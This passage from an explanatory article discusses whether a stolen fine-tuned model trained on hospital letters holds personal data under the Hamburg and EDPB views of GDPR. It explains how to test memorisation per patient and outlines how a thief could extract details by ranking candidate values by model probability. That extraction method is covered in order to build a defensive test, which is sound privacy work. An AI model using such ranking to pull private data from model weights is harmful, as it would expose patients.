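| Giving the model to another clinic | Needs a legal basis, as sharing letters would | Raises no privacy question by itself |

Under Hamburg's view, the right-hand column applies to every language model, while under the EDPB's either column could apply. Under either view, the hospital would still have to find out whether the intruder also took the letters, because engineers often keep a model and its training data on the same machines.

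Seventy-two hours is too short to design a test of memorisation and run it on 200,000 letters. The hospital should run the test before it puts the model into use and keep a list of the patients most at risk. It also needs to keep the letters, because without them it can't calculate which ones the stolen model would reveal. A hospital that erased its letters after fine-tuning, which is otherwise good practice, might know that its model leaks but not which patients to warn.

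Whether a model contains its training data matters less to a developer that trained it on expert-written tasks. The tasks contain no personal data, so privacy law doesn't require the developer to report the model's theft. The thief also gets the skills the model learned from the tasks, whether or not its weights contain their text. Memorisation would make the theft more damaging only if the thief could recover the tasks and use them to train a different model.

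### A test for a particular model

The hospital has to test individual records because a model can memorise one letter and not the next. The calibrated test can show which letters the model memorised, but the hospital also has to work out what a thief could realistically recover.

A thief who has a model's weights can recover a secret that the model rarely produces. Suppose the thief knows all but the last four digits of a patient's phone number, and the model gives the correct ending a probability of 0.2% and each of the other 9,999 endings about 0.01%. Someone sampling answers would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the correct ending, and still couldn't pick it out easily. The thief can instead calculate the probability of each of the 10,000 endings and take the most probable. A hospital testing its model should therefore rank each real detail against plausible alternatives,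 as well as checking whether the model writes it out.

The test should also cover attribute inference by a thief who knows patients' names and appointment dates. The hospital then has to break the results down by patient. If a thief could recover private details about 0.1% of the hospital's 20,000 patients, the average would look reassuring, but 20 people would be exposed and the model would fail the EDPB's standard.

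Finding even one such patient shows that the model contains personal data, so its theft would be a data breach. Finding none is weaker evidence that it does not. The EDPB points out that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the test included, and someone may invent a better attack after the file is stolen. The hospital could strengthen its case by documenting the ratio of training data to weights, which the EDPB lists as a useful record. Differential privacy with a small ε for each patient would also limit what future attacks could reveal.
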